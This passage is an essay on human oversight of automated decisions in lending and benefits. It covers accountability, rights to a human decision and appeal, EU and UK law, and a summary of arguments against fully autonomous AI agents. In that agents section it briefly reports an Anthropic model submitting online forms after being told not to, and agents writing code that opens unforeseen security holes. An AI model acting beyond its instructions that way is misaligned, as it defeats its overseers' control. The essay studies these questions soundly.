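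The supervisor wouldn't notice this fault, because the dashboard shows how many people the system refuses but not why. Requiring a loan officer to sign each refusal might not help either. An officer who saw only a score and had half a minute per file would still refuse the nurse.

The supervisor doesn't satisfy the tracing condition either, having never seen the test results and been told only to call the IT department if refusals jump. The head of lending, who approved the launch, might satisfy it after studying how the system works and where it fails. But if the supplier keeps the model secret, the head of lending, who knows the customers, won't know the model. The supplier's engineers don't know the customers, so the refusals don't trace back to anyone who understands both.

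Failing this standard doesn't excuse the lender. Somebody decided to launch a system that nobody fully understood, and that person had control over the risk in Himmelreich's sense. Himmelreich presents his account as an alternative to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's. His requires only that the outcome depended on a person's order, while theirs also requires the system to respond to moral reasons. A manager can therefore be answerable for a crude system that is not under meaningful human control.

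Meeting the standard also doesn't guarantee fair decisions. It requires a system to track the *relevant* reasons, and people disagree about which those are. A lender might believe it should avoid whole districts where many borrowers have defaulted, and a system could carry out that policy exactly. Tracing would at least identify someone who had to defend the policy.

### Control without approving each decision

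Both conditions can be met without a person approving every refusal. Tracking depends on how the system responds across many cases, and tracing depends on what somebody understood and accepted, possibly before the first application arrived.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Someone can lose control at a low level and keep it at a higher one, so a lender can stop controlling individual refusals and still control how many are wrong. To do so, it has to be able to set and change its goals, find out what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. It also needs enough capacity to deal with problems, and the goals of its different parts have to be compatible.

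The lender in the example falls short on several of these. Its goal might be to keep the rate of wrong refusals below 1 per cent for every group of applicants, but its dashboard shows only refusals, complaints and missed repayments. Because of the selective labels problem, the lender can't identify most wrong refusals from this data and would need a random audit.

Intervening is difficult too. If the supervisor stopped the automatic refusals, staff would have to decide those 4,000 applications. At ten minutes each, that would take about 667 hours a month, or four to five full-time employees. If the lender no longer employs them, stopping the wrong refusals would leave thousands of people without an answer. The supervisor will also hesitate to intervene if the sales department's bonuses depend on quick decisions.

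So the lender does not have to approve each refusal if it has tested whether the system responds to the right facts, checks samples of its decisions, and has someone who understands the system and can stop it, with staff ready to take over. These safeguards cost money, and an organisation that automates decisions to save on staff may be reluctant to pay for them.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish's term *moral crumple zone* fits the Uber operator. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and the person who takes the blame similarly protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the Air France crash of 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing. They made serious mistakes, but the automation had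 also left them badly prepared.

The lender's supervisor could easily become another example. The supervisor's name is on the rota, and they could in theory have opened the nurse's file. Danaher's account of scapegoating helps explain why people would blame the supervisor, who is the nearest person when everyone wants a culprit. Medsker and Virmani argue that the myth of autonomy creates a similar risk of liability for the less visible workers who keep supposedly autonomous systems running, such as junior operators on short-term contracts.

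Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in a 2022 article that policies requiring human oversight can make matters worse. According to Green, whom Wilson and colleagues quote, these policies assume without evidence that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He thinks the policies legitimise flawed systems and give agencies a loophole for avoiding accountability. An agency can answer critics of a new system by promising that a person will check its decisions. When a decision is wrong, the agency can blame the employee who should have caught it, which draws attention away from the managers who chose the system.

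Green's doubts about reviewers are too strong as a general rule. Allegheny County's hotline staff resisted many of the faulty scores, and the judge in Dane County probably did better than the score alone would have. But an agency that has never tested its own reviewers can't assume they are equally good. Green would require agencies to justify both the algorithm and the human check before using them.

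Defenders of human review can reply that a named reviewer with real power is better than none. The nurse could talk to that person, explain the leave and get the refusal overturned. A regulator would have someone to question about how the system works in practice. If the lender removed its reviewers because many had too little power, applicants would have only the system to deal with.

Naming a human reviewer is a good answer to the question of who is responsible only if the reviewer has the time, information, competence and authority to change a decision. A reviewer without that power may be worse than none, because the lender can blame them for the system's faults and has less reason to fix it. The lender can plant errors to test whether reviewers catch and correct them. It should also check what happened to the last person who paused the system and turned out to be wrong, because if they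 got into trouble, others will hesitate to pause it.

Reviewers also need some protection from blame, but too much makes naming them meaningless. Utah's promise not to discipline doctors merely for being named on the AI's renewals is fair to them, but it means their names add little accountability. A sensible rule would blame reviewers for carelessness with files they opened, but not for files they never saw or faults they could not have detected.

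### Duties that move up as review thins

A loan officer who carefully reads every application does several jobs. When the lender stops having someone read the applications, those jobs still need to be done, and a supervisor can't do them from a dashboard.

| What the loan officer did | Who should do it now | How |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed facts that the system handled badly | The system's designers | Test whether those facts change the result, and tell the lender about known weaknesses |
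| Checked that the refusal was right | Managers | Set a maximum error rate and check random samples from each group |
| Held back a doubtful refusal | Managers | Decide what will stop the system, and keep enough staff to take over |
| Explained the refusal and corrected mistakes | The lender as a body | Give applicants a contact who can change the result, find similar cases and pay for losses |
| Answered for the decision | The lender and the person who approved the launch | Explain the system to a regulator or court and accept the consequences |

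How much responsibility moves from loan officers to managers depends on how much the officers still review. If they properly read half of the refusals, they remain answerable for those, and the managers become answerable for the other half and for choosing which refusals the officers read.

When several people share these duties, outsiders can find it hard to tell who did what, which Bovens calls the *problem of many hands*. A forum can hold the organisation as a whole to account, or the person at the top, or every member, or each individual for their own part. Holding every member to account would be unfair to the lender's cashiers. Judging each person's part is the fairest way to assign blame and punishment, but it can take years, as it did with Robodebt. The nurse shouldn't have to wait that long, so the lender as a whole should first correct the refusal and pay, then work out whether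 anyone was careless.

The lender can do that only if it kept records. Bovens observes that people often leave before it becomes clear that their ideas didn't work, so an organisation's conduct comes from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". The lender should record at launch who approved the system, which test results they saw and what error rate they accepted. When that person leaves, a successor has to study the system and explicitly take responsibility for it, or no one who understands the refusals will be responsible for them.

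The supervisor is still responsible for watching the dashboard attentively, reporting anything odd and stopping the system when the agreed conditions are met. If the supervisor tells their managers that the dashboard can't show wrong refusals and the managers do nothing, the managers are to blame for the wrong refusals that follow.

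## Whether people are owed a human decision-maker

Suppose the lender tests its system, checks samples of its decisions from every group, names a manager to answer for them and corrects the nurse's refusal within a week. The nurse could still object that no person considered the application before the lender refused it. This objection applies equally to applicants the system was right to refuse, so better accuracy wouldn't answer it.

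In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, points out that all machine decisions have some human involvement, because people choose every system's design, goal and training data. A right to a human decision must therefore mean that a person exercises judgement about a case after the machine has classified it. Huq considers several grounds for giving people this right against the state and finds none good enough.

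### Being heard

In 2020, students in the UK protested against an algorithm that determined their exam grades, partly from their schools' past results. Some held signs that read "Your algorithm does not know me", according to *From Stem to Stern* (2024). A student could make that complaint even if the algorithm gave the right grade, because it rests on the idea that anyone with power over you should listen to you before using that power.

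*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* describes two ways to defend this idea. One sees litigants as rational agents who can argue their own case, and the other sees them as social beings whose standing depends on how others treat them. On both views, hearing someone has value even if it doesn't change the result.

Huq replies that a human decision can be undignified too. An official may rank claimants in seconds or take a dislike to one, and it is unpleasant to have a powerful stranger examine your failings. People on welfare often face stigma and may prefer a system that doesn't judge them. An official who had to sign 1,000 claims a day would have no time to listen to claimants.

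The argument therefore supports a right to a hearing, which an official's signature on a decision doesn't provide. Language models can now read a claimant's letter and ask questions about it, so claimants could explain themselves without an official. This counts as being heard if it is enough that a claimant's words can change the result, but not if another person also has to understand them. Being able to change the result may be enough for someone correcting a tax record, but it is hard to believe that it is enough for a mother explaining why she should keep her child.

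### Individual justice

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully provide *individual justice*, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. A model trained on past borrowers has to treat the nurse like earlier applicants with the same recorded features. The lender could add parental leave to those features, but that would only put the nurse in a smaller group. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly objects that predictive algorithms in court get their authority from patterns in a population, whereas courts have traditionally claimed to evaluate the individual.

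Loan officers generalise too, because they learned from earlier borrowers what a good borrower looks like. Huq adds that governments rightly rely on population-wide evidence when they require seat belts, and that unexpected facts can't change a decision if the law lists all the facts that count.

He sees a stronger case for individual evidence in decisions about what someone has already done. In his example, which draws on the philosopher Martin Smith, a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner is out and believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. If the screen had been red, the friend would not have believed it was blue, but the owner still would have.

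Suppose 90 per cent of claimants whose earnings don't match their employers' records are cheating. An agency that accuses all of them would accuse any one of them whether or not that person had cheated. This is a good reason to require evidence about a particular person before blaming them, but it doesn't show that a human must decide. A machine can use such evidence, and an official can fail to look for it.

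*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes judging data-driven rules on individualisation, uncertainty and harm. A lender could use a rough rule to choose who sees an advert, but would have to look much more closely at someone's circumstances before repossessing their home.

Binns raises the problem that human judgement can also create unfairness if only some people get it. In the benefits office, only 50 of the 1,000 daily claimants get an official's attention. Levesque (2024) uses the term *analog privilege* for a more troubling pattern, in which an elite still deals with people while everyone else gets a machine. Examples include legal services, where the well-off can pay for human representation, and content moderation, where a select few get human review.

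### Mercy, and reasons that someone can answer for

A human decision-maker can also show mercy by choosing not to apply a rule. Huq argues that this can't support a right to a human decision, because mercy is discretionary and nobody is entitled to it. But a claimant may still be entitled to ask for it. If the law lets officials waive a repayment in cases of hardship, a system that never considers a waiver denies claimants something the law offers. Human officials don't always show mercy, as Dutch parents found, or show it equally, as Black defendants found in some Virginia courts.

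People may also want reasons from someone who can answer for them. Huq replies that officials often give no reasons, that other people's minds are about as opaque as a machine, and that designers build reasons into a system before it decides anything. These are fair points, but a person who gives a reason also makes a commitment. If an official refuses a claim because the claimant missed an appointment, the claimant can ask whether others who missed one were refused too, and a tribunal can question the official. A system can print the same sentence, but nobody is committed to it unless someone at the office adopts the reason as their own. That person must understand how the system decides and be able to change the result, but a human doesn't need to decide every case separately.

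### The argument from outcomes

Following any of these arguments can harm people if humans decide worse than machines. Huq recounts that in 2018, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from the community, the city went back to having people choose where to dig, and their success rate was far lower. Having a human make the choice did not help families whose defective pipes were missed.

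Suppose officials in the benefits office get 4 per cent of claims wrong and the system gets 2 per cent wrong. With 250,000 claims a year, the officials would make 10,000 mistakes and the system 5,000. If 1,000 claimants would get a wrong decision either way, automation spares 9,000 people a mistake but gives a wrong decision to 4,000 whom an official would have judged correctly.

Anyone who wants to keep the officials has to justify that choice to the 9,000, which is very hard if all those people gain is a signature from someone who barely read the file. If the difference in accuracy is large enough, the argument even implies a duty to automate.

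Solove and Matsumi (2024) object that automation can change the decision itself by relying too much on facts that are easy to quantify. A system might predict better than officials whether a claimant will find work within six months. But if the legal question is whether the claimant had a good reason to leave their last job, the accuracy of those predictions is no reason to trust the system to decide it.

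*Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights, even if they are projected to be better off under some version of utilitarianism. The argument is most convincing when the gain is only a projection, especially one made by the company selling the system. It is less convincing when the gain has been measured, because many of the 9,000 are vulnerable too.

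Huq proposes a right to a *well-calibrated machine decision*, which requires more than accurate confidence scores. The system must have sound training data and meet common industry standards, and it should respect due process, privacy and equality, though Huq leaves much of the detail open. He would not use machines where data are lacking, where there is nothing measurable to predict or where a decision has an ethical component. That leaves many decisions to people, including much of what courts do. But a system can meet all these standards and still misjudge the 4,000.

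### When five lenders use one model

An error rate also doesn't show how the errors are spread. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of the people who could repay a loan, and 100,000 such people apply to all five. If the lenders' mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse any one of these people is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so about one person gets no loan. If all five use the same model and data, they refuse the same 10,000 people.

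The lenders make about 50,000 wrong refusals in both cases. With independent lenders, about 41,000 people get at least one, but nearly all of them can borrow from another lender. With a shared model, 90,000 people are never wrongly refused, and the other 10,000 can't borrow from anyone.

The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman call this *systemic exclusion*. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) lists related terms from other writers, including "outcome homogenization" and "algorithmic blackballing". In "The Algorithmic Leviathan" (2022), Creel and Hellman argue that an arbitrary refusal by a single lender doesn't wrong the applicant. By "arbitrary" they mean that it doesn't serve the lender's own aims. For example, a model might reject everyone from one college because the few graduates in its training data happened to default. The lender loses good customers, but it doesn't owe it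 to applicants to be good at making money. (Racial discrimination does wrong them, for other reasons.)

But if the same quirk shuts someone out of most loans or jobs, the harm is serious enough to need a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. Creel and Hellman add that so much harm may be unjustified even when the rule helps each lender.

More suppliers won't solve the problem if they all rely on the same data. Suppose half of each lender's wrong refusals come from mistakes in a credit record that all five use. About 5,000 of the 100,000 people would then get no loan, however different the five models were.

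Creel and Hellman suggest keeping several models that perform about equally well and choosing one at random for each decision. Imagine that ten of 1,000 job applicants are qualified. One model identifies all of them except Juan, and another all except Alice. An employer has no reason to prefer either model, but if every employer uses the first, Juan will never get an interview. Choosing at random gives both Juan and Alice a chance of getting one.

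The obvious drawback is that two people with identical records can get different answers on the same day. Human decision-makers already have this fault. Differences between US federal judges grew sharply after the Supreme Court gave them more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, and Huq cites research in which being assigned to a harsh judge could add six months to a sentence. A machine is consistent only about the facts it records, so it may treat a claimant who left a job out of boredom the same as one who left because of harassment.

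Differences between decision-makers help people who can try elsewhere. An applicant refused by one bank can go to another, but a claimant can't take a refusal to a different benefits office, and a defendant can't pick a more lenient judge. Within one agency, differences between officials are mostly luck for the claimant, so consistency is usually fairer. Appeals are an exception because they work only if whoever decides them makes different mistakes from the original decision-maker, and running the file through the same model again will probably repeat the error.

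### A right to contest the decision

Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. The error came to light only when one person took the trouble to look into it. Huq, who takes the case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, thinks the right response is to improve the system, since adding human review may increase the total number of errors. But later improvements would not have helped Taylor when she needed housing.

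*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) takes a middle position, proposing an individual right to challenge AI decisions alongside rules for the system as a whole. Kaminski and Urban model this right on due process, the principle that the state must use fair procedures when it takes something important from a person. The AI can decide first, and a person reviews the decision if someone objects. The benefits office would keep the system's lower error rate and give the 4,000 people the system misjudges a way to get the mistake corrected.

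How much the right helps people depends on its design. Kaminski and Urban distinguish systems with precise rules from those with general standards, and systems that regulate only the procedure from those that also give people substantive rights. A rule that the office must reply within 14 days is precise and procedural, but it doesn't help a claimant much if nothing establishes when a refusal is wrong. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that one challenge can uncover errors throughout a system. For that to happen, the agency has to look for other people with the same problem, which Australia's welfare agency failed to do under Robodebt.

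Appeals can also add errors. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the hypothetical example of wealthy parents who object to low grades that their children deserved and get a fallible person to raise the grades. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 100 claimants and rightly refuses 1,000. If 10 of the wrongly refused and 200 of the rightly refused appeal, and officials decide 90 per cent of each group's appeals correctly, the appeals correct 9 mistakes and create 20.

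An office might still accept this if going without money does much more harm than an undeserved payment. It would do better to help more of the first group appeal. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for group rights to contest AI systems. Such a right might let a disability organisation challenge a system on behalf of people who can't do so alone.

### When an appeal comes too late

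The share of wrong refusals that appeals correct is the share that people appeal multiplied by the share of those appeals that succeed. If one in ten wrongly refused people appeals and every appeal succeeds, 90 per cent of the mistakes remain. An official who reviewed decisions in advance and caught only half of the mistakes would prevent five times as many as the appeals correct. An office that wants to replace prior review with appeals therefore needs to know how many people with good cases appeal.

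The decision must also be reversible. Paying arrears doesn't reverse an eviction, and someone killed by a weapon can't appeal. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) proposes *counterfactual reparation*, which means acknowledging and repairing the alternatives that a failed AI-mediated decision closed off. If a university discovers in January that it wrongly rejected a student, it could offer a place for the following year and compensate the student for the wait. This is better than a corrected letter, but the student still loses a year.

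Some people can't complain about a wrong decision because they don't know about it. When a hotline's system wrongly leaves a child in a dangerous home, the child doesn't know that anyone made a decision. A job applicant may never learn that a tool ranked them too low for a recruiter to see. In such cases, somebody has to look for errors without waiting for a complaint, and if the harm is irreversible, they have to look before the decision takes effect.

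Prior review isn't always possible, and waiting can also do irreversible harm, for instance to a patient who runs out of medicine. In such cases, an organisation can automate only the decision that is easier to undo. The benefits office could let the system pay claims but not refuse them, or continue existing payments until an appeal is over. American credit card billing rules, which Kaminski and Urban examine, similarly let a cardholder withhold a disputed amount while the card company investigates. Huq objects that one-sided review also has victims, because money paid to an undeserving person could have gone to a needy one. His objection is a good reason to decide appeals quickly, but it only weakly justifies letting someone lose their home while they wait.

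### The case against fully autonomous agents

A right to a human decision or an appeal protects the person a decision affects. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue for human control mainly on grounds of safety. They sort agents into five levels. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three, the model chooses between paths, then selects tools, then controls how long the program continues. At the highest, it writes and runs new code, which they call full autonomy even if someone is monitoring it.

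Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, product descriptions, surveys and news reports, and considered how increasing autonomy affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They found that more autonomy can make an agent more helpful and efficient, but that it also lets errors compound over several steps and increases the risks to privacy, safety and security. At the first four levels of autonomy, developers control which code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may create a security breach that its developers didn't foresee. Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit of full autonomy to weigh against such harms, and they prefer agents that leave people some control. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) also opposes full autonomy.

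They also describe a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The incident is a strong argument for keeping a person between a warning and a nuclear launch, but people caught the error because they had other evidence to check. The testers in Anthropic's experiment also had formal control over an agent, but few of them used it.

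Supporters of full autonomy, whose views Mitchell and colleagues summarise, reply that it could help us understand human intelligence, compensate for human errors, produce large economic gains and help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that even very advanced AI should remain under some human control. Human control seems workable in crop research, where people have time to study a proposal before acting on it, but it is harder where the benefit comes from acting faster than a person can.

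Their definition of full autonomy is also open to objection. Coding agents such as Claude Code already write and run new code, so they count as fully autonomous even when a developer approves every command. Elsewhere, the paper uses the term more narrowly, to mean writing and running code *beyond predefined constraints*. An agent on a computer with no network connection can't email anyone's medical records, whatever code it writes. The argument therefore supports limits that an agent can't remove, and people who can stop it, more than a ban on agents that write code. Instructions alone are not such a limit, as Anthropic found when its model submitted online forms after being told not to.

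The review identifies possible harms but doesn't measure how often they happen. Waymo's cars injured far fewer people than human drivers did, so giving up control doesn't always increase the risk. However, California can suspend Waymo's permit, and Mitchell and colleagues want people to keep this kind of power to say no.

### Where each argument is strongest

| Argument | Strongest for | Weakest for |
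|---|---|---|
| Being heard | Custody, asylum and other cases that turn on someone's own account | Routine changes that nobody disputes |
| Individual justice | Accusations of fraud and other findings of blame | Forecasts, such as which pipes to dig up |
| Mercy and discretion | Debts and penalties that officials may waive | Fixed entitlements, such as a pension that starts at a set age |
| Outcomes | Frequent decisions with a right answer that someone can check, such as eye screening | Decisions about what a person deserves |
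| Systemic exclusion | Jobs, loans and rented homes | A public agency that is the only one of its kind |
| Contestability | Reversible decisions that the affected person knows about | Child protection and the use of lethal force |
| Against fully autonomous agents | Agents with access to weapons, bank accounts or confidential records | An agent confined to a test computer |

The need for a human decision-maker can vary within a single benefits office. The argument from outcomes supports letting a well-tested system pay straightforward claims. An accusation of fraud requires evidence about the particular claimant, and an official should hear the claimant's explanation before any penalty takes effect. Ordinary refusals are harder to settle. The system could issue them if claimants keep their existing payments while they appeal, if the official who hears the appeal judges the claim before seeing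 the system's answer, and if the office also checks refusals that nobody appeals. New claimants have no existing payments to keep, so the office would have to pay them something during the appeal or have an official read the file before refusing the claim.

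## What the law requires when no person reviews each decision

A decision's legal category can change when a person stops approving it, even if the system, data and result stay the same. When the lender's loan officers read each of its 4,000 monthly refusals and could overturn any of them, they were making the decisions with a machine's help. Once the system sends refusals without individual review and a supervisor monitors only the totals, the refusals become *solely automated decisions*, and European applicants gain rights they didn't have when an officer decided. The EU generally bans such decisions, with exceptions, while the UK generally permits them with safeguards. US federal credit law places much the same requirements on the lender whether a person or a machine refused the loan.

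### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a benefit has a legal effect. Refusing a loan usually counts as similarly significant, and the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Recommending a film normally has neither kind of effect.

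There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards, so a benefit claimant's protection depends partly on what the national parliament wrote. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

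The contract exception is the obvious one for the lender, but the case for it is weak. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, automation is unnecessary if a less intrusive method would also work, though an employer with tens of thousands of job applications may have no practical alternative. This lender's officers were reading all 4,000 refusals until recently, which took about 667 hours a month, so it can hardly argue that people can't do the work. Consent must be free, and it isn't if refusing it means getting no loan, so a lender relying on consent would have to let a person decide the application of anyone who declined.

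Mistakes about Article 22 can be expensive. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to automated decisions under the article.

### When the score is the decision

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for the lender to stay outside Article 22 by having an officer sign each refusal. The case involved SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

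The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost every consumer loan application. The Court was worried that counting only the bank's refusal would leave a gap in protection, because applicants would have to ask the bank for an explanation and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA's formula worked. It also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains.

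Under the ruling, credit agencies will find the contract exception harder to use because they have no contract with most of the people they score. The ruling also leaves open how strongly a lender has to rely on a score. If officers refuse 99 of every 100 applicants below a cut-off, the case looks like SCHUFA's, but if they refuse 70 after phoning each applicant, it probably doesn't. The test therefore depends on what officers do with the score, so a lender could move from one category to the other without changing any rule if its officers gradually stopped disagreeing with the score.

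In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a similar result in a case about Uber's decisions to deactivate several drivers for suspected fraud. Uber said that staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic and treated the deactivations as solely automated.

Regulators will soon examine employers' reviewers more closely. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, has chosen automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its coordinated enforcement in 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*. The British finding that many employers wrongly thought people made their hiring decisions suggests that the authorities will find many cases to examine.

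### What counts as an explanation

Under the GDPR, people subject to a solely automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what that means in February 2025, in a case where a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

The Court held that the customer was entitled to know which of their personal data the system had used and how it had used them to reach the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this requirement, because an ordinary person couldn't understand them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result.

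This would help the nurse whom the lender refused during parental leave. If the lender cites only a credit score, the nurse has nothing to dispute. If the lender says it would have approved the application at the nurse's normal salary, the nurse can see that the system treated a temporary fall in income as permanent, and can reply with a letter from the hospital.

But any of several changes would usually have reversed a refusal. The system might also have approved the nurse with €4,000 less debt, or for a smaller loan. Each of these explanations could be true, and the lender could give the one least likely to provoke a complaint. A good explanation would start with the facts that most affected the nurse's result, especially any that the nurse could correct.

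The Court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. A national law can't give trade secrets a blanket exemption from disclosure. The lender therefore needs a contract that lets it obtain this information from its supplier, or it may owe the nurse an explanation it can't provide.

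### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposal would allow solely automated decisions when one of the existing exceptions applies, and would let an organisation rely on the contract exception even if a person could make the same decision.

AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission wants to move away from a general ban on fully automated decisions. The change from "not allowed unless" to "allowed only if" probably matters less than this objection suggests, since the list of exceptions would stay the same. The change to the contract exception matters more, because the lender's 667 hours of human review and its officers' ability to do the work would no longer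 count against it.

A reasonable argument supports the Commission's version. Under the current test, an established lender that has always employed loan officers finds it harder to show necessity than an online start-up that never hired any, though their applicants face the same risk. But requiring the start-up to hire loan officers could also solve this problem.

Member state governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, first rejected the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*, by a network of digital rights groups, and *Datenschutz-Reform*, a German news report, both describe a February 2026 draft that deleted it. Part of the change returned in a reworded recital in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft dated 21 May. A recital is a paragraph in a law's preamble that explains its provisions. This one restates the right not to be subject to solely automated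 decisions, but also appears to keep the idea that a company may automate a decision that a person could make. The draft adds that the company should use the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. A recital can't change Article 22 by itself, but judges use recitals to interpret the law, so this one could still widen the contract exception.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, and the law firm Lewis Silkin, in its *Digital Rulebook* (2026), have summarised it. Both summaries list changes on matters such as pseudonymised data, scientific research and data breach reporting, but neither mentions automated decisions. This suggests the Council isn't asking for a major change to Article 22, though a short summary could easily leave out one recital in a 179-page text.

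Parliament has no position yet, and talks with the Council can't begin until it does (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Members have proposed 1,840 amendments, and the lead negotiators want the committees to vote before February 2027 (*Kraj cookie bannera?*, in the Croatian business magazine Lider). The privacy group noyb says most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser digital rules, while the centre-left has tried to keep the existing ones and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals (The Paypers, *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*). The current Article 22 still applies, and a lender would take a considerable risk by automating its refusals on the assumption that the exception will widen.

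### The UK's permission with safeguards

The UK has already made a larger change. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. A British lender no longer needs to show that automation is necessary for a contract, required by law or covered by explicit consent. It still needs a lawful basis for using the data, such as a legitimate interest that the applicant's interests don't outweigh.

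In return, it must tell people about significant decisions it makes about them by solely automated means, and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data. If the lender's system reads bank statements, for example, regular payments to a fertility clinic could reveal something about an applicant's health. A refusal based even partly on that information could be unlawful without explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

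Police and other law-enforcement bodies have separate rules in the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which protect people only against decisions with adverse effects. These bodies can withhold the usual safeguards, for instance to avoid prejudicing an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. That reconsideration may be the only check on the decision, because the suspect may never learn that a system made it.

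*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026), the regulator's draft guidance of 31 March 2026, sets out what makes human involvement meaningful. The reviewer should assess the decision when the review can still affect the result, and have the discretion and authority to change it. They should also understand the system's logic and limitations, and take into account the data and other factors behind the decision. The review has to happen before the organisation applies the decision to the person. Designing the system beforehand or entering the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

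The reviewer has to meet these criteria for every decision. If the lender's staff carefully check 200 of the 4,000 refusals each month before they go out, those 200 may have meaningful human involvement, but the other 3,800 don't. The ICO therefore considers ad hoc spot checks insufficient. Random audits are still worth doing, but they don't change the legal category of the unchecked refusals.

The draft also excludes cases where a system only applies a simple rule that a person has already set. For example, a shop that accepts only two brands of payment card hasn't made an automated decision about a customer who offers a third. A lender that refuses everyone under 18 could make the same argument, but one that scores applicants on their spending can't, because its system evaluates each person. Lenders should check these details against any final version of the guidance.

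When the law makes automation hard to justify, companies have a reason to hire someone to click "approve" and claim that a person decided. The clear advantage of the UK's approach is that a lender can admit that its refusals are automated and spend the money on proper appeals instead. The disadvantage is that many people with good cases won't appeal.

### Why the AI Act can allow monitoring

The EU's AI Act regulates the AI system as well as the decision. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness, deciding whether they qualify for public benefits and filtering job applications.

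Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to trust automated results too much), override its results and stop it. The oversight required depends on the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy, so a person who monitors the system without reviewing each decision can meet the standard. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, where in most cases at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

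Article 26 covers the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Under Article 27, public bodies and lenders, among others, must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use such a system. If a decision significantly affects someone and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 86 entitles them to a clear explanation of the system's role in it.

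Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether people can oversee the system, while Article 22 of the GDPR concerns whether someone was meaningfully involved in a particular decision. A lender could therefore satisfy Article 14 by giving a well-trained supervisor a good dashboard, the power to reverse any refusal and a working off-switch, yet every refusal the supervisor never opened would still be solely automated under Article 22. Conversely, a lender whose officer carefully examined each refusal would fall outside Article 22, but there would still be a breach of the AI Act if the system's provider had never explained its weaknesses.

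The lender's present supervisor, who sees only totals, probably wouldn't satisfy either. Article 86 fills a different gap by also covering decisions that a person makes based on the system's output. An applicant refused by an officer who relied on a score could ask what part the score played.

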